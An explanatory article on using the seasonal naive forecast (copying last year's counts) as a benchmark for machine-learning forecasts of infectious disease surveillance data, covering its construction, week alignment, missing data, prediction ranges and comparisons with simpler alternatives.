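# The seasonal naive forecast as a benchmark for machine-learning forecasts of infectious disease counts

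## What a seasonal naive forecast is and why models are compared with it

A seasonal naive forecast predicts that a disease will cause as many cases in a given week as it did in the same week of the previous season. If a city recorded 340 influenza cases in the second week of January last year, the seasonal naive forecast for the second week of this January is 340. Researchers use it mainly as a simple reference, comparing a model's errors with the errors of the seasonal naive forecast. A model that has learned from years of data, and perhaps from weather records or web searches, ought to come closer to the eventual count than a copy of last year's numbers.

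### Surveillance counts and the yearly cycle

Health authorities track infectious diseases by counting new cases, hospital admissions or deaths each week or month. Clinics, laboratories and hospitals report to a local or national agency, which adds up the counts for each area. Some systems instead publish a share, such as the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. Both kinds of data form a time series, with one number per week or month.

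Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, point out that even the best surveillance systems typically capture only a fraction of cases, and often report them late or revise them afterwards. In Thailand, 75% of dengue haemorrhagic fever cases reached the Ministry of Public Health within ten weeks of infection. Reporting habits also affect the counts, which can dip over holidays and jump at the end of a season, when officials prepare final reports. Forecasters of surveillance counts are therefore predicting what the system will record, and part of the yearly pattern comes from the reporting calendar. The seasonal naive forecast includes that part because it repeats last year's counts.

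The larger part of the seasonal pattern comes from the diseases themselves. Martinez (2018), in *The calendar of epidemics*, gathered evidence on the seasonality of more than 60 communicable diseases. In the northern hemisphere, influenza peaks in winter and chickenpox in spring, and polio used to peak in summer. Temperature and humidity affect how easily influenza spreads. Dengue in Thailand follows the rainy season because mosquitoes do, and measles spreads faster in term time because schools bring children together. Dowell (2001), in *Seasonal variation in host susceptibility and cycles of certain infectious diseases*, doubted that weather and crowding could fully explain these patterns, since influenza outbreaks begin at the same time in regions with different weather, and measles outbreaks are uncommon at summer camps. Dowell suggested that people's resistance changes with the length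 of the day. A seasonal naive forecast works under any of these explanations as long as the pattern repeats.

Seasonal patterns do not repeat exactly. Dowell cited the annual influenza peak in the United States as an example of regularity because its timing varied by only 5 to 10 weeks. But if the peak shifts by five weeks, a forecast that copies last year week by week puts it in the wrong month. Some diseases do not follow a yearly cycle. Martinez notes that measles and pertussis can cause large outbreaks every two or four years, because an outbreak also needs enough susceptible people, and their number takes time to build up again.

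### The terms, and three simple forecasts

The forecast origin is the date of the forecast, which may use only data available by then. The horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the value being forecast. With weekly data and an origin of Sunday 30 November 2025, the week ending 7 December is at horizon 1 and the week ending 28 December is at horizon 4. Because reports arrive late, the last reasonably complete count may be several weeks older than the origin. The seasonal period is the number of time steps in one cycle. For a yearly season, it is 52 with weekly data and 12 with monthly data. For a weekday pattern in daily data, it is 7.

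Three simple forecasts are common in the literature. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the latest observed value from the same point in the season. The last-value forecast, which many authors call persistence or "the naive forecast", repeats the most recent observation at every horizon. The seasonal-average forecast averages the values for the same week or month over several past years.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between forecast and observation, ignoring sign. The invented figures below illustrate it with four weeks of case counts at the start of a winter epidemic. The last count before the forecast origin was 80.

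| Weeks after the origin | Observed | Seasonal naive | Last-value | Seasonal-average | Some trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 105 | 90 |
| 2 | 140 | 120 | 80 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 180 | 200 | 80 | 150 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 190 | 80 | 140 | 185 |
| MAE | | 20 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

### Why an error figure needs a reference

Whether an MAE of 17.5 cases a week is good depends on how many cases a place usually records and on the time of year. It would be very good in a city that records 2,000 cases a week but useless in a village that records 20. Counts near the seasonal peak are larger and more variable than counts in the trough, as Lauer and colleagues observe, so a model tested mostly in the trough will have small errors because those counts are easier to predict.

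The usual remedy is to divide the model's error by the error of a reference forecast for the same weeks and places. In the table, 17.5 divided by 20 gives a relative error of 0.875, so the model's error was one eighth smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. A value of 1 means the errors are equal, and a value above 1 means the reference did better. Dividing removes the units and much of the effect of how hard a season is to forecast, since a hard season usually increases both errors. The result also depends on which reference is used. Against the last-value forecast, the same model has a relative error of 0.27.

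The seasonal naive forecast is a natural denominator partly because it has no fitted parameters, so it cannot overfit and careless tuning cannot weaken it. It also takes very little computation. Anyone with the same data can reproduce it, so readers can check a published comparison or add the forecast to a study that left it out.

The seasonal naive forecast is a useful benchmark mainly because it already contains the yearly pattern. A copy of last year's curve rises every winter and falls every spring, so a model's forecasts can often look impressive on a plot of several years just by doing the same. Dividing the model's error by the error of the seasonal naive forecast shows whether the model improves on repeating last year's counts.

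*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (2026) compared the system with two references. The first drew values at random from each province's observed dengue incidence. The second was a seasonal average, a running mean for each calendar month over all earlier years, with records going back to August 2002. Any method that captures the rainy season should beat random draws, so the seasonal average is the harder test. The evaluators chose it to measure how much the full system, with its many models and input variables, improved on plain averaging.

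A good fit to past data does not show how much a model improves on a simple reference forecast. Lauer and colleagues compared 202 candidate models of annual dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. The model that fitted the training years most closely used 14 explanatory variables. When they predicted each training year from the others, a model with 5 variables did best. On five later years not used in the selection, a model with a single variable had the lowest error, about 20% below that of a reference built from each province's ten-year median.

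### From weather forecasting to leaderboards

Meteorologists established the practice of judging forecasts against a simple reference, such as the historical average for the date. They call a forecast's improvement over the reference its "skill". A common skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's error. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

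Public competitions in business and economic forecasting came to use simple methods as standard benchmarks. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that the fifth, a contest on Walmart's daily unit sales, kept the last-value and seasonal naive forecasts as benchmarks because they were the simplest methods anyone could use.

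Textbooks spread the practice further. Early in their free online book *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos apply the overall mean, the last-value forecast and the seasonal naive forecast to quarterly beer production. The section, *Some simple forecasting methods*, presents such methods mainly as benchmarks for more elaborate ones. *Forecasting principles and practice the pythonic way*, published in 2025 by the International Institute of Forecasters, announced a Python edition with a new chapter on neural networks.

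Hyndman also helped build the seasonal naive forecast into an error measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The textbook's reading list, OTexts' *Further reading*, traces MASE to a 2006 paper by Hyndman and Koehler. For seasonal data, MASE divides a model's error over the test period by the average error of the seasonal naive forecast over the earlier part of the same series. A MASE below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model beat the seasonal naive forecast in the test period, because that period may have been easier or harder to forecast than the earlier one.

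Today's general leaderboards also score the seasonal naive forecast on the test period. Most of their entries are pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained on many unrelated time series that forecast a new one from its history without re-estimating their parameters (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, included the seasonal naive forecast alongside classical statistical models, neural networks and pretrained models. Its overall score is the geometric mean, across the 97 tasks, of a model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026, *$t_0$*). With this average, a halved error on one task and a doubled error on another cancel out, and the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly 1.

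By September 2026, all 18 pretrained models in Meyer and colleagues' comparison had clearly beaten the seasonal naive forecast. The best, TimesFM-3.0, reached 0.46 on a score for whole ranges of possible values and 0.67 on MASE, which evaluates a single central forecast. The MASE score is the one to compare with MAE results, and it means the model's error was about a third smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's.

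In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) express the same comparison as a skill score over 100 tasks, with the seasonal naive forecast at 0. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, they assign it the seasonal naive forecast's error for that task. Developers now routinely report their results on this scale. For example, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports sixth place among 29 methods for a model built for ordinary data tables and never tuned on time series.

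In Meyer and colleagues' September 2026 figures, the best skill on fev-bench was 48.7%, meaning roughly half the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Yet the seasonal naive forecast won 12.9% of its task-by-task comparisons with the other entries, counting ties as half a win. A model with a large average lead can still do worse than copying last year's values on particular series, and disease counts could easily be among them. Only 8 of fev-bench's 96 datasets and 5 of GIFT-Eval's 55 concern health, so a high rank on either leaderboard is weak evidence that a model forecasts dengue or influenza well.

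### What passing and failing mean

If a model cannot beat the seasonal naive forecast in a test, a health department could have done as well or better in that test by copying last year's numbers. According to *Statistical Baselines*, the page where the public leaderboard TS-Arena explains its reference methods, when a pretrained model loses, the leaderboard's operators suspect a wrong setting for the series' frequency or horizon, or a fault in the data, before they suspect the model. These checks are sensible for anyone whose own model fails. A model can also lose by chance. If the test covers a single season that happened to resemble the one before, the seasonal naive forecast will look more accurate than it usually is.

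Beating the seasonal naive forecast is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be useful. In the M5 competition, where teams forecast shop sales, 1,972 of 5,507 teams (35.8%) beat it with their final entry. Another 713 had submitted an entry during the contest that would have beaten it, but chose a different one for the final judgement. Makridakis and colleagues think this was probably because the teams' own validation scores misled them. The organisers also ran a stronger benchmark, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, which is a classical method that gives recent observations the most weight. Only 415 teams beat that, so about four in five of the teams that beat the seasonal naive forecast still lost to a standard method that most forecasting software can run. Forecasting shop sales with many zero days is a different problem from forecasting weekly disease counts, so these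 proportions may not carry over.

Likewise, the invented model in the table beat the seasonal naive forecast by an eighth but tied with the seasonal-average forecast. Last year's counts include noise peculiar to that year, and averaging several years removes some of it without any learning. A model can beat the seasonal naive forecast by removing the same noise, or by following the most recent weeks, which that forecast ignores.

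## Building the forecast from surveillance data

The seasonal naive forecast takes one line of arithmetic, so most of the work is deciding which past week to treat as "the same week" and what to do if its count is missing or unreliable.

### The rule

The forecast for h steps after time t is

ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − m⌈h/m⌉)

Here y is the series of observed counts, t is the position of the latest observation available at the forecast origin, h is the horizon and m is the seasonal period. The term ⌈h/m⌉ is h/m rounded up to a whole number, which is the number of seasons to step back. For a forecast four weeks ahead with m = 52, 4/52 rounds up to 1 and the forecast is y(t−48), the count from 48 weeks before the latest one. For a forecast 60 weeks ahead, 60/52 rounds up to 2 and the forecast is y(t−44).

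Rounding up ensures that the forecaster already has the value. The product m⌈h/m⌉ is at least h and less than h + m, so the rule always uses one of the latest m observations. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) state the rule in this form in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, a benchmark built on 11 epidemic datasets. Many authors write the shorter y(t+h−m), which gives the same value when the horizon is at most one season. *TERN* (2026), a paper on influenza forecasting, uses it with m = 52. But with daily data and m = 7, a ten-day forecast in the shorter form uses y(t+3), which is still in the future. In a retrospective test, where one file holds the whole series, the code will still run, and the reference forecast will look much more accurate than it could have been at the time.

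The invented series below shows the rule at work. The last count before the origin is 110.

| Weeks after the origin | Last year's count (the forecast) | This year's count | Seasonal naive error | Last-value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 180 | 230 | 50 | 120 |
| 3 | 260 | 340 | 80 | 230 |
| 4 | 310 | 400 | 90 | 290 |
| MAE | | | 62.5 | 170 |

Both forecasts are too low in every week. The last-value forecast stays at 110 while the epidemic grows. The seasonal naive forecast rises with last year's epidemic, which was smaller than this year's. It also does not use this year's counts, so a forecaster who forecasts again a week later, having seen 150 cases where last year had 120, still gets 180, 260 and 310 for the remaining weeks.

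The seasonal naive forecast needs one full season of history before the first forecast origin. Lyu and colleagues gave the neural networks in their benchmark only the latest 12 observations, but let the seasonal naive forecast use older counts, since a forecaster would have had them. They made no seasonal naive forecast when the count from one season earlier did not exist.

### Choosing the seasonal period

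The seasonal period is exactly 12 for monthly data, but 52 is an approximation for weekly data because a year does not contain a whole number of weeks. *Complex seasonality*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's OTexts textbook, gives the average as 365.25/7, or about 52.18. Since 52 weeks are 364 days, the forecast copies a week that began one calendar day later in the previous year, or two days later if a 29 February lies in between. A day or two hardly matters for epidemics whose peaks move by several weeks. The error grows with longer lags, reaching about six days after five years, so averages over many seasons should match weeks by date.

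Forecasting software may choose m for the user. AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, infers m from the frequency of the data unless the user sets it. If a program sets m to 1 for weekly data, the rule returns y(t) at every horizon, and the output labelled "seasonal naive" is the last-value forecast. Users can usually detect this by printing four consecutive weekly forecasts, because all four will be the same number.

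### Week 53 and moving holidays

Health agencies number the weeks of the year. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) describes the epidemiological week as a standard unit for comparing a period with the same period in earlier years, or with other countries. These weeks run from Sunday to Saturday. Week 1 is the first with at least four days in the new calendar year, according to the New Mexico Department of Health's *MMWR Week Description and Corresponding Calendar Dates (2006-2025)*. MMWR is the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most years have 52 weeks and a few have 53.

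After a 53-week year, "the same week last year" can mean either the week 52 weeks earlier or the week with the same number, and the two differ for the whole following year. CDC's *MMWR Week Log (2025-2026)* has a week 53 in 2025 and none in 2026. Thanksgiving falls in week 47 of 2026, and 52 weeks earlier it fell in week 48 of 2025. Christmas likewise moves from week 52 to week 51. Since reported counts often dip over holidays, matching by week number would put last year's dip one week too late.

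Week 53 of 2025 has no match under the same-number method, because 2024 had only 52 weeks. Counting back 52 weeks gives the week of 29 December 2024 to 4 January 2025, a sensible match because both weeks contain New Year's Day. Forecasters who compute a typical value from several seasons need a different solution. The forecasting package epipredict, from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, pools any week-53 counts with those from the weeks on either side of the new year (*R/step_climate.R*).

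Counting back 52 weeks is the better default, but it does not align every holiday. Thanksgiving 2024 came 53 weeks after Thanksgiving 2023, and Lunar New Year moved almost three weeks, from 29 January in 2025 to 17 February in 2026. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, classes patterns that do not fit the western calendar as non-periodic. Where a moving holiday strongly affects transmission or reporting, a forecaster can match the surrounding weeks by their distance from the holiday. This uses no future information, because holiday dates are known years ahead. The forecaster should choose the alignment before anyone sees the test results, since trying several and keeping the most convenient one would bias the comparison.

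### Missing weeks, rates and late reports

If a week is missing from last year's data, the seasonal naive forecast has no value for that week this year. If the file stores missing weeks as zeros, the forecast would repeat those false zeros a year later, perhaps in the middle of an epidemic. Lyu and colleagues list several sources of zeros in surveillance data, including delayed or batched reports, holidays, agencies that hide small counts for privacy, and weeks when there really were few or no cases. Forecasters therefore need to separate true zeros from missing values before they make any forecasts.

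If a week is really missing, the forecaster can use the same week from two years ago or interpolate between last year's neighbouring weeks. Interpolation is safe because both neighbours are far in the past. The forecaster can also leave the week out, as long as the model's forecast for that week is left out too. When history is missing, Lyu and colleagues require the two forecasts to be compared on the same origins.

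Gaps close to the forecast origin need more care. Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, used daily COVID-19 cases from 46 countries, some of which did not report every day. They spread each reported total evenly over the days it covered and excluded countries with more than a ninth of reporting days missing. Spreading totals gives a complete series, but if a country publishes a weekly total on Sunday, the filled-in value for Tuesday contains information that was not available until Sunday, so a forecast with a Tuesday origin should not use it.

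Copying last year's count assumes that the number of people under surveillance has not changed. If it has, the forecaster should copy last year's rate per head and multiply it by this year's population. The correction is usually small. If a district grows from 500,000 to 510,000 people, a forecast of 310 cases becomes 316. The correction is much larger if the surveillance network changes. A network that expands from 20 hospitals to 25 of similar size will record about a quarter more admissions even if the disease has not changed. Rates also help when a study covers many places, because errors in counts are largest in the most populous places, which would dominate the average.

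Late reports affect the seasonal naive forecast much less than the last-value forecast. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) found that in the winter of 2025 the latest week's count of COVID-19 cases regularly rose in the next round of data. Counts of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) hospitalisations also rose, but by less. According to the paper, this probably biased its forecasts downwards but would have affected estimates of past trends less. With weekly data and a four-week horizon, the seasonal naive forecast uses a count that is 48 weeks old, by which time most late reports have arrived.

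Suppose that in the invented series the latest count, 110, was first reported as 90. The last-value forecast's MAE would rise from 170 to 190, while the seasonal naive forecast's would stay at 62.5. A test that uses only final data would therefore understate the last-value forecast's error. Old counts can still change, such as when an agency corrects its records or adopts a new case definition, so a dated copy of the data is worth saving.

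### When "seasonal" means the day of the week

With daily data, most software and many papers set the seasonal period m to 7, so the forecast for a Wednesday is the count from the most recent observed Wednesday. At a horizon of exactly seven days, the forecast is y(t+7−7) = y(t), which is the same as the last-value forecast, as Lyu and colleagues point out. The two forecasts are also identical at 14, 21 and 28 days, so a table that includes both at any of these horizons shows the same forecast twice.

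The weekly version also loses the protection against late reports, because it copies the newest and least complete counts. Repeating the weekday pattern does not always help either. On daily US COVID-19 cases, Lyu and colleagues found a root mean squared error (which gives large misses extra weight) of 1.12 for the seasonal naive forecast with m = 7, and 1.03 for the last-value forecast.

Komodromos and colleagues used the weekly version in their European study. They forecast daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus one to seven days ahead, training some models on Cyprus alone and others on many European countries. They compared XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a Transformer neural network with several simple forecasts. The first test period covered the second half of the largest wave and the final wave, the second covered a stretch without waves, and the third covered the last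 part of the series. The figures below are mean absolute errors, first for daily counts and then for seven-day totals.

| Forecast | Daily, test 1 | Daily, test 2 | Daily, test 3 | 7-day total, test 1 | 7-day total, test 2 | 7-day total, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value | 445 | 69 | 210 | 2,472 | 324 | 1,078 |
| Mean of the last seven days | 492 | 47 | 155 | 3,122 | 294 | 910 |
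| Seasonal naive, m = 7 | 503 | 63 | 193 | 3,122 | 294 | 910 |
| XGBoost, Cyprus only | 461 | 53 | 153 | 2,671 | 247 | 745 |
| XGBoost, all countries | 361 | 40 | 116 | 2,029 | 198 | 594 |

For seven-day totals, the seasonal naive forecast and the mean of the last seven days have identical errors. The first repeats the last seven counts and the second repeats their average seven times, so both forecast the same total. Including both adds nothing to a study that scores only weekly totals.

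The XGBoost model trained on Cyprus alone had a lower daily error than the seasonal naive forecast in all three tests, but the last-value forecast beat the model in test 1, and the mean of the last seven days beat it in test 2. The model trained on all countries beat every simple forecast in the table in all three tests. Its relative error against the weekly seasonal naive forecast was 0.72, 0.63 and 0.60, which is good evidence that the extra countries helped.

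These figures don't show whether the models could predict a yearly cycle, because the weekly seasonal naive forecast contains no information about the previous winter. Copying the previous year's counts would have predicted poorly in Cyprus anyway, since waves there began in December 2020, April, July and December 2021, and June 2022. Readers of any study with daily data therefore need the value of m to interpret a claim that a model "beat the seasonal naive forecast".

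Daily data can also be forecast from the previous year's values, using a period of 364 days rather than 365 so that Mondays match Mondays. But single days are noisy, and OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* warns that comparing a day with the same day a year ago makes little sense unless something forces the seasonal pattern to be smooth. It is usually better to add the days up into weeks and use m = 52.

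### From a single number to a range

Health departments planning beds or staff need to know how far a forecast might be off, and scores for ranges can only compare a model with a reference that also gives a range. Past errors of the seasonal naive forecast provide one. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the online textbook, notes that the forecast is optimal when each observation equals the one a season earlier plus random noise. If that were true, the past year-on-year differences would be a sample of the noise. The steps for weekly data are:

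1. For each past week that has a partner a year earlier, compute log(1 + count) minus log(1 + the count 52 weeks before). Use no week after the origin.
2. Sort these differences and take the quantiles wanted. For a 95% range, these are the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of the differences lie.
3. Add each quantile to the log of 1 + the seasonal naive forecast, reverse the logarithm, and subtract 1.
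4. Replace any negative result with zero.

Differences between the logarithms of counts correspond to ratios between the counts, which suits epidemics because counts vary more when they are high. In the invented series, last year's four counts were 40 to 80 below those of the year before. Subtracting 80 from a summer count of 15 would give −65 cases, whereas multiplying it by a ratio of 0.75 gives about 11. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Komodromos and colleagues applied the same transformation to their case counts to reduce the influence of extreme values and exponential growth.

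A simpler range can be calculated by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as in AutoGluon's seasonal naive model. On raw counts, this range is symmetric and can fall below zero. Manokhin (2026) explains in *Report the Floor* that the range in the textbook formula widens with the square root of the number of seasons stepped back. It therefore stays the same width for the first year of a weekly forecast with m = 52, but becomes 1.41 times as wide on the eighth day of a daily forecast with m = 7.

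Manokhin's alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It sorts the absolute seasonal differences from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈(n+1) × 0.95⌉, where n is the number of differences, as the margin above and below the forecast. A 95% range needs at least 19 differences, because with fewer, the position falls past the end of the list. Manokhin's *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) keeps the signs of the differences, so the range can extend further in one direction, and mixes in counts from the same point in earlier seasons.

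Ranges built this way tend to be too narrow. In tests on six datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and visits to Wikipedia pages, simple ranges from absolute differences contained the true value 84–85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Ranges from signed differences contained it 89% of the time, and those from DeepNPTS, a neural network, 66%. None of the datasets concerns disease, and yearly epidemics are probably harder because the history contains so few seasons. The theory behind these ranges assumes that past and future errors are interchangeable, but errors in successive weeks of one epidemic are not, so it is sensible to check how often the ranges contained the true count in earlier seasons.

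Differences from quiet summer weeks may be a poor guide to winter, so a forecaster can pool only differences from weeks near the target date, for example three on each side. With ten years of data, that leaves seven weeks from each of nine pairs of years, or 63 differences. Each place should usually have its own pool. The documentation of epipredict's *climatological forecaster* recommends separate quantiles for each place when the data are counts, because population size sets their scale. The package also cuts ranges off at zero by default. It has an option to make them symmetric, but users should set this option explicitly because the help page, *climate_args_list*, says it is on by default, while the function's own settings have it off.

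The invented series includes counts from two years ago, which are enough for a small range calculation. Each value in the ratio column is (1 + last year's count) divided by (1 + the count from the year before).

| Weeks after the origin | Two years ago | Last year (the forecast) | Ratio | 80% range | This year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 120 | 0.75 | 90–160 | 150 |
| 2 | 240 | 180 | 0.75 | 135–240 | 230 |
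| 3 | 330 | 260 | 0.79 | 195–347 | 340 |
| 4 | 390 | 310 | 0.80 | 233–413 | 400 |

The differences between the logarithms are −0.29, −0.29, −0.24 and −0.23. All are negative because last year's epidemic was smaller than the one before. If the forecaster keeps the signs, the range for the first week is only 90 to 95, below last year's count of 120 and far below the 150 cases that occurred.

The 80% ranges in the table use absolute differences instead. With four differences, Manokhin's rule for an 80% range uses the largest, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. This amounts to multiplying or dividing the forecast by about 1.33, and all four of this year's counts fall inside the resulting ranges. That is only weak evidence that the ranges are reliable, because errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated. One large season pushed all four counts towards the top of their ranges, and a slightly larger one would have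 pushed all four above them.

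## Choosing which simple forecasts to compare against

A seasonal average is less noisy than last year's count alone, and the last-value forecast uses the newest count, so either can be harder to beat than the seasonal naive forecast. The difference in difficulty depends on how far ahead the forecast is, how many years of data are available and how regular the season is.

### What averaging several years gains

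Suppose the count in a given week of the year equals a fixed seasonal level plus noise with variance σ², and the noise is independent from year to year. The seasonal naive forecast's error is then this year's noise minus last year's. Because the two are independent, their variances add, so the error variance is 2σ². Half of it comes from this year's noise, which no forecast can predict, and the other half comes from copying last year's count.

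If counts at a given time of year equal a constant seasonal level plus independent noise with variance σ², the seasonal naive forecast has error variance 2σ². Averaging the counts from that time of year over n past years reduces the noise variance in the forecast to σ²/n. The error variance is then σ²(1 + 1/n), and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is √((1 + 1/n)/2) times that of the seasonal naive forecast.

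| Years averaged | Error variance | RMSE relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seasonal naive) | 2σ² | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.5σ² | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.33σ² | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.2σ² | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.1σ² | 0.74 |
| Level known exactly | σ² | 0.71 |

A model trained on ten years of data might learn only the average seasonal curve. Its RMSE would still be about 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, which would look like a solid result in a paper. If the noise is normally distributed, its MAE would be lower by the same percentage. Most of this gain comes from the first few years of data, so even with a short record, the average curve is a much harder benchmark to beat than last year's curve.

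The seasonal level is rarely fixed, however, because populations grow, vaccines arrive and reporting improves. If the level takes a random step with variance τ² each year, the seasonal naive forecast's error variance becomes 2σ² + τ². The n-year average's becomes σ²(1 + 1/n) + τ²(n+1)(2n+1)/(6n), because its older years are further out of date. A ten-year average then beats the seasonal naive forecast only if the standard deviation of the yearly steps is less than about 0.56 times that of the noise. For a three-year average, the threshold is about 1.1 times. Three to five years is therefore a safer window where surveillance or vaccination is changing.

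Averaging also flattens the peak. Suppose one winter peaked at 400 cases in week 2 and another at 400 in week 6, and each had 100 cases in the other's peak week. The average is 250 in both weeks. If the next winter is equally likely to follow either pattern, the average misses by 150 every time, while a copy of one winter misses by 300 half the time and is exact otherwise. The expected MAE is 150 for both, but the RMSE is 150 for the average and 212 for the copy. So whether averaging beats copying can depend on the error measure.

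In the invented series, a trained model now forecasts 140, 205, 290 and 340 cases for the four weeks after the origin.

| Weeks after the origin | This year's count | Trained model | Seasonal naive | Two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| 2 | 230 | 205 | 180 | 210 |
| 3 | 340 | 290 | 260 | 295 |
| 4 | 400 | 340 | 310 | 350 |
| MAE | | 36.25 | 62.5 | 31.25 |

The model has a relative error of 0.58 against the seasonal naive forecast but 1.16 against the two-year average, so a department would have done better by averaging its counts from the previous two years. The model's forecasts are also within 10 cases of that average in every week, which suggests that it learned little beyond the average curve. The average did unusually well here because the epidemic two years ago happened to be close in size to this year's. It halved the seasonal naive forecast's error,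 whereas the expected cut from the derivation is about 13%.

### Why the last-value forecast wins at short horizons

The derivation treated each year's noise as a single draw for a single week. In real epidemics, departures from the seasonal level last for weeks. If influenza is 30% above its usual level this week, it will probably be well above the usual level next week too. The last-value forecast benefits from this, but it misses any rise or fall in the seasonal curve between the origin and the target week.

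Let ρ be the correlation between departures one week apart, so that departures h weeks apart have correlation ρ^h, and let d be the change in the seasonal level over those h weeks. The last-value forecast's mean squared error is

d² + 2σ²(1 − ρ^h)

Suppose each count is a seasonal mean that repeats every year plus a deviation with variance σ², and that deviations h weeks apart have correlation ρ^h. If deviations a year apart are roughly uncorrelated, the seasonal naive forecast has an expected squared error of about 2σ² at every horizon. The last-value forecast has an expected squared error of d² + 2σ²(1 − ρ^h), where d is the change in the seasonal mean over the horizon, so it is better when d² is smaller than 2σ²ρ^h. As the horizon grows, d² usually rises and ρ^h falls, so the last-value forecast loses its advantage.

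The table below uses ρ = 0.9, a noise standard deviation of 40 cases and a seasonal level that rises by 15 cases a week. The last column is for a forecast that adds part of the latest departure from the seasonal level to the seasonal level of the week being forecast. If the latest count was 50 above its seasonal level, the forecast is that week's seasonal level plus 0.9 × 50 for one week ahead, or plus 0.81 × 50 for two weeks ahead. The column assumes that the forecaster knows the seasonal level exactly.

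| Horizon (weeks) | Last-value RMSE | Seasonal naive RMSE | Ten-year average RMSE | Level plus part of latest departure RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 57 | 42 | 17 |
| 2 | 39 | 57 | 42 | 23 |
| 3 | 54 | 57 | 42 | 27 |
| 4 | 69 | 57 | 42 | 30 |

The last-value forecast is more accurate than the ten-year average up to two weeks ahead, and more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast up to three. If the seasonal level rose by 30 cases a week, the last-value forecast would already be less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast at two weeks. Near the peak and in the trough, where the curve is flat, the last-value forecast could remain more accurate at much longer horizons. A change-over horizon estimated from a whole year of data is therefore an average over very different periods.

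The last column matters most for judging models. One week ahead, a rule with a seasonal curve and one correlation has a relative error of 0.31 against the seasonal naive forecast. A machine-learning model with a relative error of 0.35 at the same horizon may therefore not have learned anything that this rule lacks.

Forecasts of South African influenza also lose accuracy as the horizon lengthens. In *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing*, the last-value forecast had the lowest RMSE one week ahead, nationally and in three provinces. Its national RMSE was 0.47 at one week and above 1.0 by week four. The paper's regression model had reported national errors of 11.93 to 24.78. These are so much larger that the two sets of errors may be on different scales, in which case they can't be used to rank the forecasts.

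A forecaster can combine the season with this year's level without estimating ρ by multiplying the rest of last year's curve by the ratio of this year's latest count to last year's count in the same week. In the invented series, once the first week's 150 cases are known, the ratio is 150/120 = 1.25. Another reference forecast ignores the season and continues the latest growth rate, which is 150/110 = 1.36.

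| Weeks after the first origin | This year's count | Last-value | Seasonal naive | Two-year average | Growth continued | Last year × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 205 | 225 |
| 3 | 340 | 150 | 260 | 295 | 279 | 325 |
| 4 | 400 | 150 | 310 | 350 | 380 | 388 |
| MAE | | 173 | 73 | 38 | 35 | 11 |

The invented figures make the rescaled curve look more accurate than it would be on real data, because this year's epidemic stays close to 1.3 times last year's. Real ratios are unstable early in a season, when three cases this year against one last year would triple the whole forecast. Continuing the growth rate is risky near a peak. If weekly cases have just risen from 340 to 400, it gives 471, 554 and 651 for the next three weeks, when the epidemic may already be falling.

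### How hard the last-value forecast is to beat

Lyu and colleagues tested these ideas on a larger scale in SpatialEpiBench, to see whether counts from neighbouring regions improve forecasts. They compared 11 neural networks that can use a map of which regions share a border with three methods that treat every region separately: the last-value forecast, DLinear (a simple linear model) and a basic ARIMA model that predicts from the latest count.

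The benchmark has nine daily and two weekly datasets. One covers influenza-like illness in the United States from 2010 to 2019, and the others cover COVID-19 or respiratory illness and deaths since 2020. In the rolling-origin evaluation, the team trained each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations, forecast from the next eight origins, then moved forward and trained again. Horizons ran from one to four weeks for weekly data and from one to 28 days for daily data.

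Every method was more accurate than the last-value forecast in fewer than half of its predictions. Almost all had a higher RMSE on almost every dataset. For influenza-like illness, every method did worse than the last-value forecast one week ahead, and a few did slightly better four weeks ahead, as the formula above predicts.

The last-value forecast assumes no growth, so it should fail while an epidemic is growing. The team therefore identified the periods when each region's counts were rising significantly and scored those separately. All but two methods still did significantly worse than the last-value forecast, with errors up to 12% higher. The methods badly underpredicted during outbreaks and slightly overpredicted at other times. In one COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year's Eve, several methods forecast only small increases, and others picked up the outbreak only near its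 end.

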